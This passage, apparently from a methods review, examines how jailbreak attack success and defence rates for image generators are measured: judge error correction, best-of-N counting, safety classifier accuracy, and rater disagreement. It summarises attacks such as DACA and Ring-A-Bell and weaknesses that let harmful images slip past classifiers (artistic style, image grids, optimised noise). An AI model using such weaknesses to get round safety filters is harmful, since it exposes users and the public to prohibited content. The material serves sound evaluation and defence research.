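The right-hand side of the error formula equals FPR + (TPR − FPR) × a. Subtracting FPR and dividing by TPR − FPR gives

a = (flagged fraction − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on medical screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for automatic judges and notes that it works only if TPR and FPR differ.

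For the 1,000 images, the estimate is (0.18 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.10, which is the true rate. For systems A and B, the estimates are (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 and (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60, both of which equal 0.50.

Teo and colleagues applied a correction of the same form to gender counts. They had measured CLIP's accuracy on photographs of real faces, and the error rates carried over well to generated images. But the task was easy, since CLIP was right about 98.7% of the time.

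### When the correction fails

Error rates measured on one kind of output may not hold for another. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested this using 6,642 human labels of language-model replies to five kinds of attack. Automatic judges that had agreed closely with people in earlier tests often did little better than chance, and their accuracy varied with both the attack and the model. The study probably understates the judges' accuracy over all replies, because people labelled only replies that another automatic judge had flagged. This left out most of the plain refusals, which are easy to judge. The variation between attacks is still a good reason not to borrow error rates from a standard test set. The subject of the prompts matters too. In *CuRSE-Bench* (2026), filters on one image generator passed 94.4% of culture-specific harmful prompts and 83.6% of the control prompts.

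*A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects attack success rates more simply, by multiplying them by the judge's precision, the share of flagged outputs that are harmful. For the 1,000 images, this gives 0.18 × 0.5, or 0.09. The result is slightly too low because the method removes false alarms but does not add back the harmful images the judge missed.

Precision also changes with the true rate of harm, even if TPR and FPR stay the same. For a judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1, precision is 90% when half the images are harmful, 50% when a tenth are, and about 8% when one in a hundred is. A researcher who measured precision on an undefended generator and applied it to a well-defended one would therefore greatly overstate the remaining harm.

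The Rogan–Gladen correction divides by TPR − FPR, so it becomes unstable when the judge is close to chance and this difference is small. If the flagged fraction is off by 0.02, the estimate is off by 0.025 when the difference is 0.8, but by 0.2 when it is 0.1. When the two rates are equal, the judge flags harmful and harmless outputs equally often, so the flagged fraction carries no information about the rate of harm.

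Errors in the estimated FPR can have a similar effect. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one judge's FPR was estimated from three human labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. With three labels, the estimated FPR can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. If it is 1/3 and TPR is higher, any flagged fraction below 1/3 gives a negative estimate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that flagged nothing in a batch of conversations where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. With nothing flagged, the formula gives a rate of zero or less.

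A correction can also make a comparison worse when it uses one set of error rates for two systems. For systems A and B, averaging the rates gives a TPR of 0.83 and an FPR of 0.23. The corrected estimates are 0.38 and 0.62, although both true rates are 0.50. The correction widens the false gap from 14 points to about 23 because it divides the gap by 0.60, the TPR minus the FPR.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives a real example from a comparison of how accurately two language models answered biology questions. The first model was 4.8 points more accurate than the second. An automatic judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind, and a correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 33.0 points behind (95% confidence interval 19.4 to 49.3). The judge barely distinguished correct from incorrect answers for the first model (the equivalent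 of TPR − FPR was 0.09) and did somewhat better for the second (0.38). Using separate error rates for each model moved the estimate close to zero, but the interval ran from −63.5 to +52.8 points.

Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's TPR − FPR for each system and a confidence interval for the difference between systems. A large difference is a clear warning against using shared error rates, but a small one is not enough to justify them. On mathematics questions, the interval included zero, yet correcting both models with shared error rates put one 8.9 points behind the other when their true accuracies were almost equal. Chouldechova and colleagues likewise recommend measuring the judge's errors separately for each system and attack method.

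### Combining human and automatic labels

Measuring a judge's error rates requires human labels, and those labels also measure harm directly. Lee and colleagues therefore ask when a judge is worth using at all. The variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

[F(1 − F)/n + (1 − a)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + a² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / (TPR − FPR)²

where F is the flagged fraction among n automatically judged outputs, and people have labelled m₀ harmless and m₁ harmful outputs to measure the error rates. Judging more outputs shrinks only the first term.

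If the judge has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1, the true rate is 10%, and people label 200 randomly chosen images, about 180 of those images will be harmless and 20 harmful. Even with unlimited automatic labels, the 95% confidence interval then extends about 5.2 percentage points either side of the estimate. The 200 human labels alone give a narrower interval of 4.2 points either side.

By Lee and colleagues' criterion, this judge improves on human labels alone only when the true rate is between about 17% and 83%. A judge with equal error rates on harmful and harmless outputs doesn't help at any true rate if it is right less than 85% of the time. None of the seven judges they tested on human preferences between chatbot replies met the criterion, though one judge did on an easier benchmark. For rare harms, a modest random sample checked by people may therefore be better than a large sample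 labelled by a judge and corrected for its errors.

Prediction-powered inference uses the same labels more efficiently. It starts from the human estimate and adjusts it according to how typical the labelled sample looks to the judge:

estimate = H + λ × (F_all − F_labelled)

Here H is the share of the labelled images that people call harmful, F_labelled is the share of the same images that the judge flags, F_all is the share it flags in the large set, and λ is a weight. Suppose that people call 22 of the 200 labelled images harmful, and the judge flags 40 of them (20%) but 18% of the large set. The labelled sample seems to contain slightly too many harmful-looking images, so the estimate should come down. With a weight of 0.49, the best value in this example, the estimate is 0.11 + 0.49 × (0.18 − 0.20), or about 0.10, and the interval narrows to about 3.2 percentage points on either side.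 With a weight of 1, the interval would be no narrower than with human labels alone.

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, even if the judge is biased. If the judge is close to chance, the best weight is close to zero and the method relies almost entirely on the human labels. A very poor judge can still make the estimate inaccurate. In the biology comparison, Fiedler found that this method got the direction of the gap right but estimated its size at 14.9 points instead of 4.8.

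According to *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025), the method's main assumption is that the labelled and unlabelled items come from the same distribution. A researcher who compares two defences therefore needs a random labelled sample from each. The table lists what each estimate requires, based on Lee and colleagues' comparison.

| Estimate | What must hold |
|---|---|
| Flagged fraction | The judge's misses and false alarms cancel out |
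| Human labels alone | The labelled sample has the same rate of harm as the full set |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | The judge has the same TPR and FPR on both |
| Prediction-powered inference | The judge's misses and false alarms leave the same net error on both |

Suppose a researcher has people label outputs from an undefended generator, half of which are harmful, and uses those labels to correct the flagged fraction for a defended generator with a true rate of 10%. With a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1, the judge flags 18% of the defended generator's outputs. Prediction-powered inference with a weight of 1 leaves the estimate at 18%, because misses and false alarms cancel on the undefended generator, making the correction zero. The Rogan–Gladen correction gives 10%, provided that the defence has not changed the judge's error rates. A defence may well change them, so fresh labels from the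 defended generator are safer for either method.

Using automatic labels without correction is even riskier. Confidence intervals that treated automatic labels as correct missed the true value in every application in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), the paper that introduced the method.

### Counting tries and counting goals

An attack success rate usually counts goals, such as obtaining a particular prohibited image, and many studies allow several tries at each goal. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in K tries is

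1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

With p = 0.01 and K = 392, the probability of at least one success is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 0.98. An attack that fails on 99% of attempts can have a success rate of 98% if one success in 392 attempts is enough to count.

Chouldechova and colleagues take the figure of 392 replies per goal from a published comparison of two attacks on the language model Llama 2. The attack with a reported success rate of 0.31 had one reply per goal. The attack with a rate of 0.89 had 392, from which a scoring model picked the most promising. The two rates measure different things, so they do not show which attack works better for the same number of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing one medical treatment's two-year survival rate with another's three-year rate.

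They also measured the effect of repetition by itself. With one try at each of 100 requests, the success rate stayed at about 20% under most sampling settings. But the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose as the settings made the replies more random. This is because the average chance of success can stay the same while its spread across requests changes. If 20 of the 100 requests always succeed and the other 80 never do, both rates are 20%. If every request succeeds a fifth of the time, the one-try rate is still 20%, but the rate for 49 tries is almost 100%.

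In another test, repeating unaltered requests 50 times gave a success rate of 0.83 on a version of Llama 2. The best of 17 specialised attacks in an earlier study reached 0.88, and many of the others were below 0.6. The comparison is only approximate because the two studies used different judges, but it shows that an attack with many tries needs a baseline in which the plain request is repeated as many times. For perturbed images, the equivalent is to generate the same number of images from the unperturbed prompt.

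Repeated tries also give the judge more chances to flag a harmless output. With a false positive rate of 1%, independent errors and 392 tries, a system that never produces harm would have an expected attack success rate of 98%. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an attack that makes up to 10,000 tries per request had the highest success rate before the results were corrected for precision and the lowest afterwards.

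The label on a rate may not show how it was calculated. Chouldechova and colleagues found that some studies use "Top-1" for the best result on each goal and others for the best single attack across all goals. If ten versions of an attack each succeed on a different ten of 100 goals, the first method gives 100% and the second 10%. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) avoids some of this confusion by writing the success rate after N attempts as ASR@N and distinguishing it from the chance of success per attempt.

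The counting rule can also hide how much a defence helps. If a defence cuts the chance of harm per try from 2% to 1%, the defence rate rises from 98% to 99% with one try, and from about 0.04% to 2% with 392 tries. Both improvements look negligible, although the defence prevents half of the harmful outputs.

### What a defence rate counts

A defence rate combines several outcomes that matter differently to users. The system may refuse the request, return a black image or produce a harmless picture, and most scoring rules count all of these as defended. A system that blocks every request therefore scores 100%.

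The table shows four invented systems that each receive 100 perturbed requests for harmful content and 100 harmless requests. The judge makes no errors. A picture is fitting if people accept that it shows what the user asked for.

| System | Harmful requests refused or blacked out | Harmful requests given a harmless picture | Defence rate | Harmless requests refused | Harmless requests given a fitting picture |
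|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks everything | 100 | 0 | 100% | 100 | 0 |
| Makes every picture vague | 0 | 95 | 95% | 0 | 30 |
| Filters selectively | 85 | 5 | 90% | 5 | 90 |
| Has no defence | 0 | 90 | 90% | 0 | 95 |

The defence rate ranks the two least useful systems highest. A researcher can identify the system that blocks everything by its refusal rate on harmless requests, but identifying the one that makes every picture vague requires checking whether the pictures fit the requests. As in the ten-image example, a system with no defence can still score well, so the researcher also needs to test the same generator with the filter switched off.

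In *OVERT*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested image generators with harmful prompts and with harmless prompts that sound risky. They counted a missing or fully masked image as a refusal, and a response as safe if it was a refusal or if at least two of three vision-language models classified the image as harmless. For harmful prompts, the share of safe responses minus the share of refusals is therefore the share that produced an image classified as harmless.

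The generators that looked safest on the harmful prompts also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones (rank correlation 0.898). Some of this correlation may come from the definition of safety, which counts every refusal of a harmful prompt as safe. Cheng and colleagues also chose harmless prompts that were likely to trigger refusals, so the refusal rates are probably higher than in ordinary use. The surrounding system also matters a great deal, since DALL-E 3 refused 7.5% of harmless prompts about private individuals through its programming interface and 88% through ChatGPT.

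*SafeGuider* (2025) reports how often a defended generator produces an image for a harmless prompt, and notes that filters outside the generator often return a black image when they reject a prompt. Defences that alter the generator itself, such as SafeGen, produced an image every time. This rate does not measure image quality. According to *PromptSafe*, SafeGen's method of removing unsafe content often leaves images vague or without recognisable meaning. *PromptSafe* therefore also reports the CLIP score on harmless prompts, as *T2I-RiskyPrompt* does. For text generators, *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* (2026) reports refusals separately to distinguish them from harmless answers.

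A defence may also get credit for refusals by the model it protects. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, placed filters in front of models that accept images and text. Each blocked request produced a fixed message, so the researchers could count the filter's blocks separately from the model's refusals. When one text filter received disguised requests as an attacker would send them, it blocked 28 to 30 out of 100 and the models refused another 34 to 44, so the filter accounted for 41% to 45% of all blocks and refusals. Its share was zero when the requests arrived by a route it did not check, and 99% when the researchers gave it the undisguised request, which no real filter would receive.

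Zhang and colleagues also tested a model with no filter or other added defence. Only 3% of plainly worded harmful requests succeeded, so its defence rate was already 97%.

A filter's selectivity can be measured as the percentage of harmful requests it blocks minus the percentage of harmless requests it blocks. This is the same TPR − FPR calculation used for the judge, and it gives zero for a filter that blocks everything or nothing. In a test, one text filter blocked all 100 harmful requests and another blocked 81. When the harmless requests were chosen to look suspicious, the difference was 22 points for the first filter and 71 for the second, so the first was much less selective even though it blocked more harmful requests.

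### Red teaming that looks for examples

Red teaming means trying to make a system misbehave in order to find its weaknesses. Chouldechova and colleagues do not object to red teaming done to find examples rather than to estimate rates. They describe such work as a kind of existence proof, which can also reveal problems nobody had thought to test for.

One harmful image, confirmed by a person, shows that a generator can produce such an image, no matter how many tries it took or how often an automatic judge raised false alarms. An unsuccessful search is weaker evidence. If 392 independent tries produce no harmful image, the chance of harm per try could still be as high as about 0.76%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, a million similar requests would produce about 7,600 harmful images.

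## Safety classifiers checked against human labels

Researchers estimate a safety classifier's true and false positive rates by comparing its labels with those people gave the same images. The results vary widely between classifiers and between tests. In one test, the best classifier found 86% of the harmful images and the worst found 4%, but the worst one agreed well with people in another test. The human labels are also uncertain, because people often disagree about whether an image is harmful.

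### How the common judges work

Many studies from 2026 still use small classifiers that are several years old. One of them, Q16, converts an image into a CLIP vector and compares it with two stored vectors, one for morally positive images and one for morally negative ones. Its developers tuned the stored vectors on labelled photographs instead of describing each class in words, as Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) explain in *UnsafeBench*. Stable Diffusion's built-in filter also uses CLIP vectors but compares them with 20 fixed concepts, such as "nude" and "porn". Multihead Detector passes the CLIP vector to a separate small classifier for each type of harm, such as violence or hate.

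NudeNet, which does not use CLIP, detects exposed body parts and gives each detection a confidence between 0 and 1. Researchers choose which parts count as unsafe and the minimum confidence required. *AEGIS* (2026) uses a threshold of 0.5 and *SHIFT* (2026) uses 0.6. Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, use 0.8 to reduce false alarms. A detection with a confidence of 0.7 would therefore mark an image as unsafe in the first two studies but not in the third.

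The choice of which body parts to count matters as much as the threshold. *SHIFT* counts an image as inappropriate if Q16 flags it or if NudeNet detects any of nine exposed parts, which include feet, armpits and bellies. A picture of a swimmer would probably count as inappropriate under this rule.

Newer judges are vision-language models that receive the image and a written policy. Kil and colleagues' nudity rubric has four labels: no person, a fully covered person, partial exposure (such as a swimsuit) and full nudity. The wording of the policy affects the verdicts. When Qu and colleagues asked GPT-4V only to classify images as safe or unsafe, its F1 score was 0.61. The score rose to 0.68 when they added definitions of the unsafe categories, and to 0.71 when they also told the model to disregard its own definition.

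*GuardPaint* (2026) compared five vision-language models on borderline images, including bikinis, contact sports and Greek nude sculpture, because all five handled obvious violations easily. Asking the models for step-by-step reasoning did not reliably improve the labels, and on ambiguous images the reasoning sometimes contradicted the final label.

A vision-language model may also refuse to assess an image. Qu and colleagues counted refusals as unsafe verdicts, as did *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* (2026) when GPT-4o refused to score some images. This rule works if the model refuses only harmful images, but any refusal of a harmless image becomes a false alarm.

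### UnsafeBench

To test eight classifiers, Qu and colleagues searched for images using 158 terms based on OpenAI's content policy for DALL-E at the time. The policy had 11 categories, including hate, violence, self-harm and sexual content. The researchers collected 5,815 web images from the LAION-5B dataset and 7,117 generated images from the website Lexica.

Two of the researchers labelled every image as safe, unsafe or not applicable (for example, too blurry to judge). A third labelled the images they disagreed on, and the majority decided. Removing the not-applicable images left a dataset of about 10,000, of which 40% were unsafe.

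The annotators agreed moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47. If they used the three labels about as often as those labels appear in the final data, two annotators agreed on roughly two-thirds of the images.

The main metric was F1, which combines precision P with the true positive rate R:

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

Many researchers combine Q16 with NudeNet and count an image as unsafe if either flags it. This combination reached an F1 of 0.665 over the categories the two classifiers cover. Flagging every image in the full dataset would give a precision of 0.40 and a true positive rate of 1, for an F1 of 0.57. GPT-4V had the best overall result, 0.709, but it is now several generations old, so its score is mainly of historical interest. The results for Q16 and NudeNet still matter because studies such as *SHIFT* rely on these classifiers.

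Q16 had the best F1 on hateful images, 0.533, while GPT-4V scored 0.423. Q16 missed 31% of the hateful images and wrongly flagged 17% of the others. GPT-4V missed 14% but wrongly flagged 43%. Both classifiers missed 58 of the hateful images, including some that showed swastika tattoos or a well-known antisemitic caricature.

These error rates and F1 scores imply that about 16% of the images in this category were hateful. At that share, Q16 would flag about 25% of the images and GPT-4V about 49%. If half of the images had been hateful, both classifiers would have had an F1 of about 0.75. F1 therefore depends on the share of hateful images as well as on the classifier, and a low score does not show whether the classifier flags too many images or too few.

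The table gives F1 scores for sexual images, the category that most of the classifiers cover.

| Classifier | Web images | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion filter | 0.833 | 0.727 |
| LAION's NSFW detector | 0.783 | 0.678 |
| NudeNet | 0.650 | 0.596 |
| Multihead Detector | 0.692 | 0.815 |
| GPT-4V | 0.866 | 0.827 |

Multihead Detector, which was trained on generated images, did better on them than LAION's detector and NudeNet, which were trained on real images. This suggests that a classifier's training data affects how well it works on a generator's output. An error rate measured on photographs may therefore understate the error on generated images.

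### Artistic style, grids and pixel noise

Qu and colleagues noticed that classifiers often missed nudity and violence in pictures with an artistic style and in grids of smaller pictures. To test whether these features caused the errors, they started with 40 web images that the classifiers had judged correctly. They made six versions of each in an oil-painting style of increasing strength, and three with grids of different sizes.

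Removing cases in which the content had changed left 17 original images and 153 versions of them. NudeNet, LAION's detector and Q16 generally made more errors as the style became stronger or the grid larger. The sample is too small to estimate the size of the effect precisely, but comparing versions of the same image gives better evidence of a cause than comparing two collections.

A perturbed prompt that makes a generator produce a painting instead of a photographic image could therefore lower the flagged fraction without removing the harmful content. Qu and colleagues applied the same policy to both kinds of image, though a painted wound may not be as harmful as a photographed one.

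They also added faint noise to images that each classifier had judged correctly. With random noise, the five small classifiers still judged at least 99.9% of the images correctly, and the vision-language model LLaVA about 95%. Noise of the same maximum strength that was optimised to mislead the classifier reduced accuracy far more. With one optimisation method, the small classifiers correctly judged at most 0.3% of the images, while LLaVA correctly judged 71% of the web images and 59% of the generated ones.

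A perturbed prompt does not normally add optimised noise to the image, so this weakness matters mainly when someone alters the image itself. That case is serious, because the classifier would flag almost none of the harmful images even though they would look the same to a person.

### True and false positive rates for generated images

For JailbreakDiffBench, Jin and colleagues tested image classifiers on 6,000 harmless and 5,439 harmful human-labelled pictures from ten generators. They report true and false positive rates, which, unlike F1, can be used directly in the error formula from the previous section. The last column of the table shows the expected fraction flagged if 30% of a generator's outputs are harmful.

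| Classifier | True positive rate | False positive rate | Flagged fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 | 0.410 | 0.064 | 16.7% |
| Multihead Detector | 0.535 | 0.042 | 19.0% |
| Multihead Detector, fine-tuned | 0.547 | 0.058 | 20.4% |
| Azure image moderation | 0.214 | 0.001 | 6.5% |
| OpenAI moderation | 0.040 | 0.003 | 1.4% |
| LlavaGuard | 0.449 | 0.041 | 16.3% |
| GPT-4o | 0.864 | 0.029 | 28.0% |

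For Q16, the calculation is 0.3 × 0.4095 + 0.7 × 0.0635, or about 0.167. The same generator's measured rate of harmful images would thus be 1.4% with one judge and 28% with another. GPT-4o's figure is close to the true rate partly because its errors offset each other. Missed harmful images lower the figure by 4.1 percentage points, and false alarms raise it by 2.0.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of such differences. OpenAI's moderation service classified 54.2% of the images correctly, but a classifier that flagged nothing would have been correct on 52.5%. Some of the misses may also occur because the benchmark's harmful prompts include political disinformation and copyright infringement, which a classifier for nudity or violence is not designed to detect.

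*When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, 2026) reports a very different result for OpenAI's service. Two annotators labelled 400 generated images, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.786, and resolved their disagreements through discussion. OpenAI's service agreed with the final labels on 89.2% of the images, compared with 73.5% for a classifier from an earlier study, Unsafe Diffusion, and 59.0% for the Stable Diffusion filter.

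A judge can have a true positive rate of 4% and still show high agreement with people. If only 11% of the 400 images were harmful, a judge with the error rates in the table would agree with people about 89% of the time. However, Leng and colleagues also report that the service flagged 47% of one generator's images on one set of prompts, and a judge with those error rates could not flag more than 4% of any large set.

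The service must therefore have behaved differently in the two studies, perhaps because they used different versions, settings or kinds of images. In Jin and colleagues' test, its scores ranked a harmful image above a harmless one only 50.4% of the time, close to guessing, so a different threshold would not have helped.

### Judges that know what to look for

In *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, annotators recorded the visible elements that made the images from each prompt risky. The judge receives this description and checks whether an image contains those elements, which is a narrower question than whether the image is harmful.

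As the judge, a small version of the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL recognised 71.0% of the risky images when given only general definitions of the categories, and 91.8% when given the specific description. The largest gain was for illegal trade, from 2.4% to 86.0%. Q16 averaged 47.9% over the 14 categories. LAION's detector averaged 17.1%, although it recognised 97.8% of explicit pornography.

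The 91.8% is probably a true positive rate, not accuracy in the usual sense. Scores as low as 0.1% for LAION's detector suggest the test contained only risky images, since a detector that rarely flags anything would have done well on safe ones. On such a test, a judge that always answered "yes" would score 100%. Naming the element might also make a model too ready to say it is present. Testing on safe images would reveal this.

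The method, like a CLIP score against a description of suspected content, requires someone to know in advance what to look for. If a prompt describes a weapon but a perturbation makes the generator draw a nude, a judge that checks only for the weapon would label the image safe.

Kil and colleagues used a rubric for each type of harm, so they did not need a description for every prompt. They compared the labels from Qwen3-VL-8B with the majority vote of human annotators on 328 images. There were four possible labels, and the model's label matched the majority's for 62.2% of the images. Agreement was highest for sexual content, at 83.7%, and lowest for harassment, at 45.0%.

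People labelled 34 of the images as full violations. The model gave that label to 32 of these, but to 85 images in total, 2.5 times as many as people did. Its true positive rate was 94% and its false positive rate was 18%. The images came from an undefended generator and two defended ones, but Kil and colleagues report agreement only by type of harm. The error rates could differ between the generators, which would distort a comparison of the defences.

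A judge can also be accurate when it scores two images differently but often give both the same score. Kil and colleagues had the model score both images in each of 672 safety pairs from MJ-Bench, the benchmark on which CLIP score favoured the more harmful image. When the two scores differed, the model gave the safer image the higher score 94.7% of the time. Counting ties as errors lowered this to 41.8%, so the model must have given both images the same score in more than half of the pairs.

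### Damaged images and safe verdicts

A garbled picture may pass a safety classifier because it shows nothing recognisable. Leng and colleagues gave seven generators 50 unsafe prompts from the message board 4chan, many with complicated wording. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large produced damaged images, such as meaningless patterns or pictures of the prompt's words, 80.0% of the time. Janus Pro, a multimodal language model that can generate images, produced none. OpenAI's moderation service labelled 99.4% of all the damaged images as safe.

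To test whether the unsafe words caused the damage, the researchers replaced them with harmless ones. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large still produced damaged images 75.5% of the time, so the main problem seems to be that the model could not interpret the sentences. On another set of prompts, translated into Chinese, the service flagged none of the images from either version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 tested.

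A perturbation that makes a prompt hard to read could lower the flagged fraction by producing meaningless patterns, even though labelling such patterns as safe is not really a mistake.

The rubrics in Kil and colleagues' study have a separate label for images with no relevant content, and these images do not count as successes for a defence. The model gave this label to 79 of the 83 images that people had labelled this way, and to no other images. The label does not measure damage alone, because it also covers clear pictures of something irrelevant.

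The change in scoring can change the results substantially. On 60 prompts about self-harm, Q16 flagged only 13.3% of the images from a defence called SLD-Max, the lowest share for any defence in the comparison. Under the rubric, only 5.0% of SLD-Max's images counted as successes, and the rest were full violations or irrelevant. A low flag rate is therefore weak evidence of a good defence, although the disagreement does not show which judgement is correct for a particular image.

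### Judges that helped to build the defence

As with CLIP scores, a good result is weaker evidence that a defence works when the same classifier helped to build it. *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* uses NudeNet to guide the generator, so it adds LLaVA and GPT-4o as judges.

*Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a generator with a reward based on NudeNet and OpenAI's moderation service, then tests it with Q16, which wasn't used in training. The ranking of the defences stayed the same, which makes it less likely that the generator had merely learned to satisfy the two classifiers in the reward. The result doesn't show how much harm remained, because Q16 missed 59% of the harmful images in Jin and colleagues' test.

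### What human labels can settle

Even a perfect judge would appear to make errors if the human labels contained mistakes. Suppose 100 of 1,000 images are harmful, and annotators correctly label 90 of them but also label 45 of the 900 harmless images as harmful. A perfect judge would flag the 100 harmful images, which include only 90 of the 135 that annotators labelled harmful, so its measured true positive rate would be 67%.

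That calculation assumes every image has a correct label. This is reasonable when the question is whether a wound is visible, but less so when it is whether a picture demeans a group of people. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) studied disagreement about harm using 1,000 prompt-image pairs. They recruited 637 raters from 30 groups defined by age, gender and ethnicity, and each pair received about 20 to 30 ratings on a five-point scale of harmfulness.

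Agreement between the raters was only 0.24, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Rastogi and colleagues had favoured pairs on which earlier raters disagreed, so agreement on ordinary images would probably be higher. Some of the disagreement was between demographic groups. The probability that a randomly chosen woman would give a higher harm score than a randomly chosen man was 0.55, and for a Black rater compared with a white rater it was 0.57. These small differences can change whether a pair is judged safe. In simulations with five-person panels, panels of Black, Latinx or South Asian raters each flagged 24 to 28 of the 450 pairs about bias that panels of other raters considered safe.

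A larger panel would reduce random variation in the average rating, but researchers would still have to decide whose view should count, either by stating a policy or by naming the group whose judgement they want to measure. They can then report how many raters called each image harmful and check whether the main comparison holds at different cut-offs. Disagreement over individual images matters less if a perturbation raises the share of harmful images at every reasonable cut-off.

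Prompting a model to represent a particular group is not yet a good substitute for asking the group's members. Rastogi and colleagues gave a small Gemma model the same rating task. Its ratings correlated with human ratings at about 0.02 without demographic information and 0.23 with it. Larger models might do better.

Annotators may consider the prompt as well as the image when they choose a label. In *Just a strange pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025), one prompt asked for red paint over a sleeping man. Most raters marked the resulting image as violent, and some wrote that the paint looked like blood. Others noted that the prompt said it was paint. A judge that sees only the image cannot take the prompt into account, so a researcher should decide whether the label applies to the image alone or to the image with its prompt.

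Wang and colleagues also found that distorted faces and poor image quality contributed to perceived harm. People may therefore mark a damaged picture as disturbing that a classifier marks as safe. If a perturbation lowers image quality, the rates of harmful output measured by people and by the classifier could move in opposite directions, even though the generator has added no violence or nudity.

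The labels on test prompts also need checking. Jin and colleagues had people relabel I2P, a widely used set of prompts meant to produce inappropriate images. The labellers classified 36.3% of the prompts as safe or unrelated to image safety. A defence tested on I2P may therefore get credit for prompts that didn't need a defence.

### Why few classifiers detect bias

Rastogi and colleagues compared three existing ways of judging safety: raters trained in a safety policy, and the classifiers LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma. All three labelled the same 307 of the 450 bias pairs (68%) safe, along with 38% of the sexually explicit pairs and 35% of the violent pairs. Someone had originally submitted every pair as unsafe, and the diverse panel also considered many of the bias pairs harmful. The trained raters, like the classifiers, missed many of these.

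One reason is that most classifiers have a different target. NudeNet detects body parts, and Stable Diffusion's filter checks for sexual concepts. Judges that cover hate tend to focus on explicit content. Kil and colleagues' rubric counts extremist symbols and mocking caricatures as hate, and ordinary portraits of people from different groups as safe. This is sensible for a single portrait but misses a skew across many portraits.

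Some stereotypes are visible only when several pictures appear together. Wang and colleagues describe a set of pictures in which every man was Black. The set was marked as a stereotype by 26 raters, one of whom wrote, "I am unsure why all the pictures represent black people".

Bias can vary independently of the fraction of images flagged. Leng and colleagues gave several generators prompts that asked for sexually explicit images without specifying gender, and two people labelled the gender of the people shown. Bagel depicted women in 80.0% of cases and Janus Pro in 18.0%. A classifier that flagged every explicit image would not detect this difference.

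## Comparisons of attacks and defences that report both metrics

How attacks or defences rank can depend on the metric, the test prompts and the judge. Studies that report both image-text similarity and attack success or harm rates show this most clearly, because both numbers come from the same system.

### Five attacks on one generator

Jin and colleagues tested five published attacks on the same 400 prompts for prohibited content. They used BLIP, which, like CLIP, was trained on pairs of images and texts, to measure how closely the images matched the original prompts. They separately used GPT-4o to judge whether each image matched. The table gives the results for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

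| Attack | Bypass rate | Attack success rate | Success rate after human checking | BLIP similarity | Images matching the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DACA | 57.00% | 8.25% | 8.00% | 4.75 | 30.0% |
| PGJ | 51.75% | 5.75% | 5.50% | 5.05 | 37.2% |
| SneakyPrompt | 7.00% | 7.00% | 6.75% | 5.09 | 30.1% |
| MMA | 4.75% | 4.75% | 4.75% | 4.88 | 58.4% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 0.50% | 0.50% | 0% | 5.25 | 35.0% |

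Ring-A-Bell had the highest BLIP similarity, but people confirmed none of its successes. DACA had the lowest similarity and the most confirmed successes. Ring-A-Bell also had the highest similarity and the lowest confirmed success rate on each of the seven generators in the comparison, and DACA had the lowest similarity on each. The attacks ranked differently on the two measures of similarity. MMA's images matched their prompts most often according to GPT-4o but came fourth on BLIP similarity.

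Part of the explanation is that similarity and success were measured on different sets of images. Only two Ring-A-Bell prompts passed both filters on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Two images could only give a match rate of 0%, 50% or 100%, so the reported 35% must also count images from prompts that the filters blocked. BLIP similarity probably counts them too. If so, Ring-A-Bell's high score comes mostly from images that no user would have received.

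On Stable Diffusion 1.5, DACA had 33 successful attacks and SneakyPrompt had 28, a difference of less than one standard error if we treat the attempts as independent. SneakyPrompt had the higher attack success rate on five of the other six generators and tied on the sixth, although DACA had a much higher bypass rate on all of them.

### What the human check covered

Jin and colleagues count an attack as confirmed only if the image passed both filters, GPT-4o labelled it harmful, and at least three of five annotators agreed. Human checking can therefore remove false alarms but cannot add harmful images that GPT-4o missed, so the human-verified rate can never exceed the automatic one.

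For DACA on Stable Diffusion 1.5, 228 prompts passed the filters, GPT-4o labelled 33 of the images harmful, and people confirmed 32. Only images that GPT-4o labelled harmful could count towards the success rate, so the other 195 could not raise it. If one in ten of those was harmful, the true success rate was about 13%, not 8%. The drop from 228 to 33 was due to GPT-4o, and people agreed with almost all of its harmful labels for DACA. This contradicts Jin and colleagues' suggestion that the low verified rates show that people often did not find the released images harmful.

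Having people check a random sample of the 195 images that GPT-4o labelled harmless would have tested whether it missed harmful ones. If they had checked 60 and found none harmful, the share of harmful images among the 195 would probably have been below about 5%.

The check showed that the share of false alarms varies between attacks. Across the seven generators, people confirmed 171 of the 179 DACA images that GPT-4o had labelled harmful, but only 7 of the 18 Ring-A-Bell images. Eighteen images are too few for a precise estimate, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the two attacks need different corrections for false alarms.

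### The same attacks against other filters

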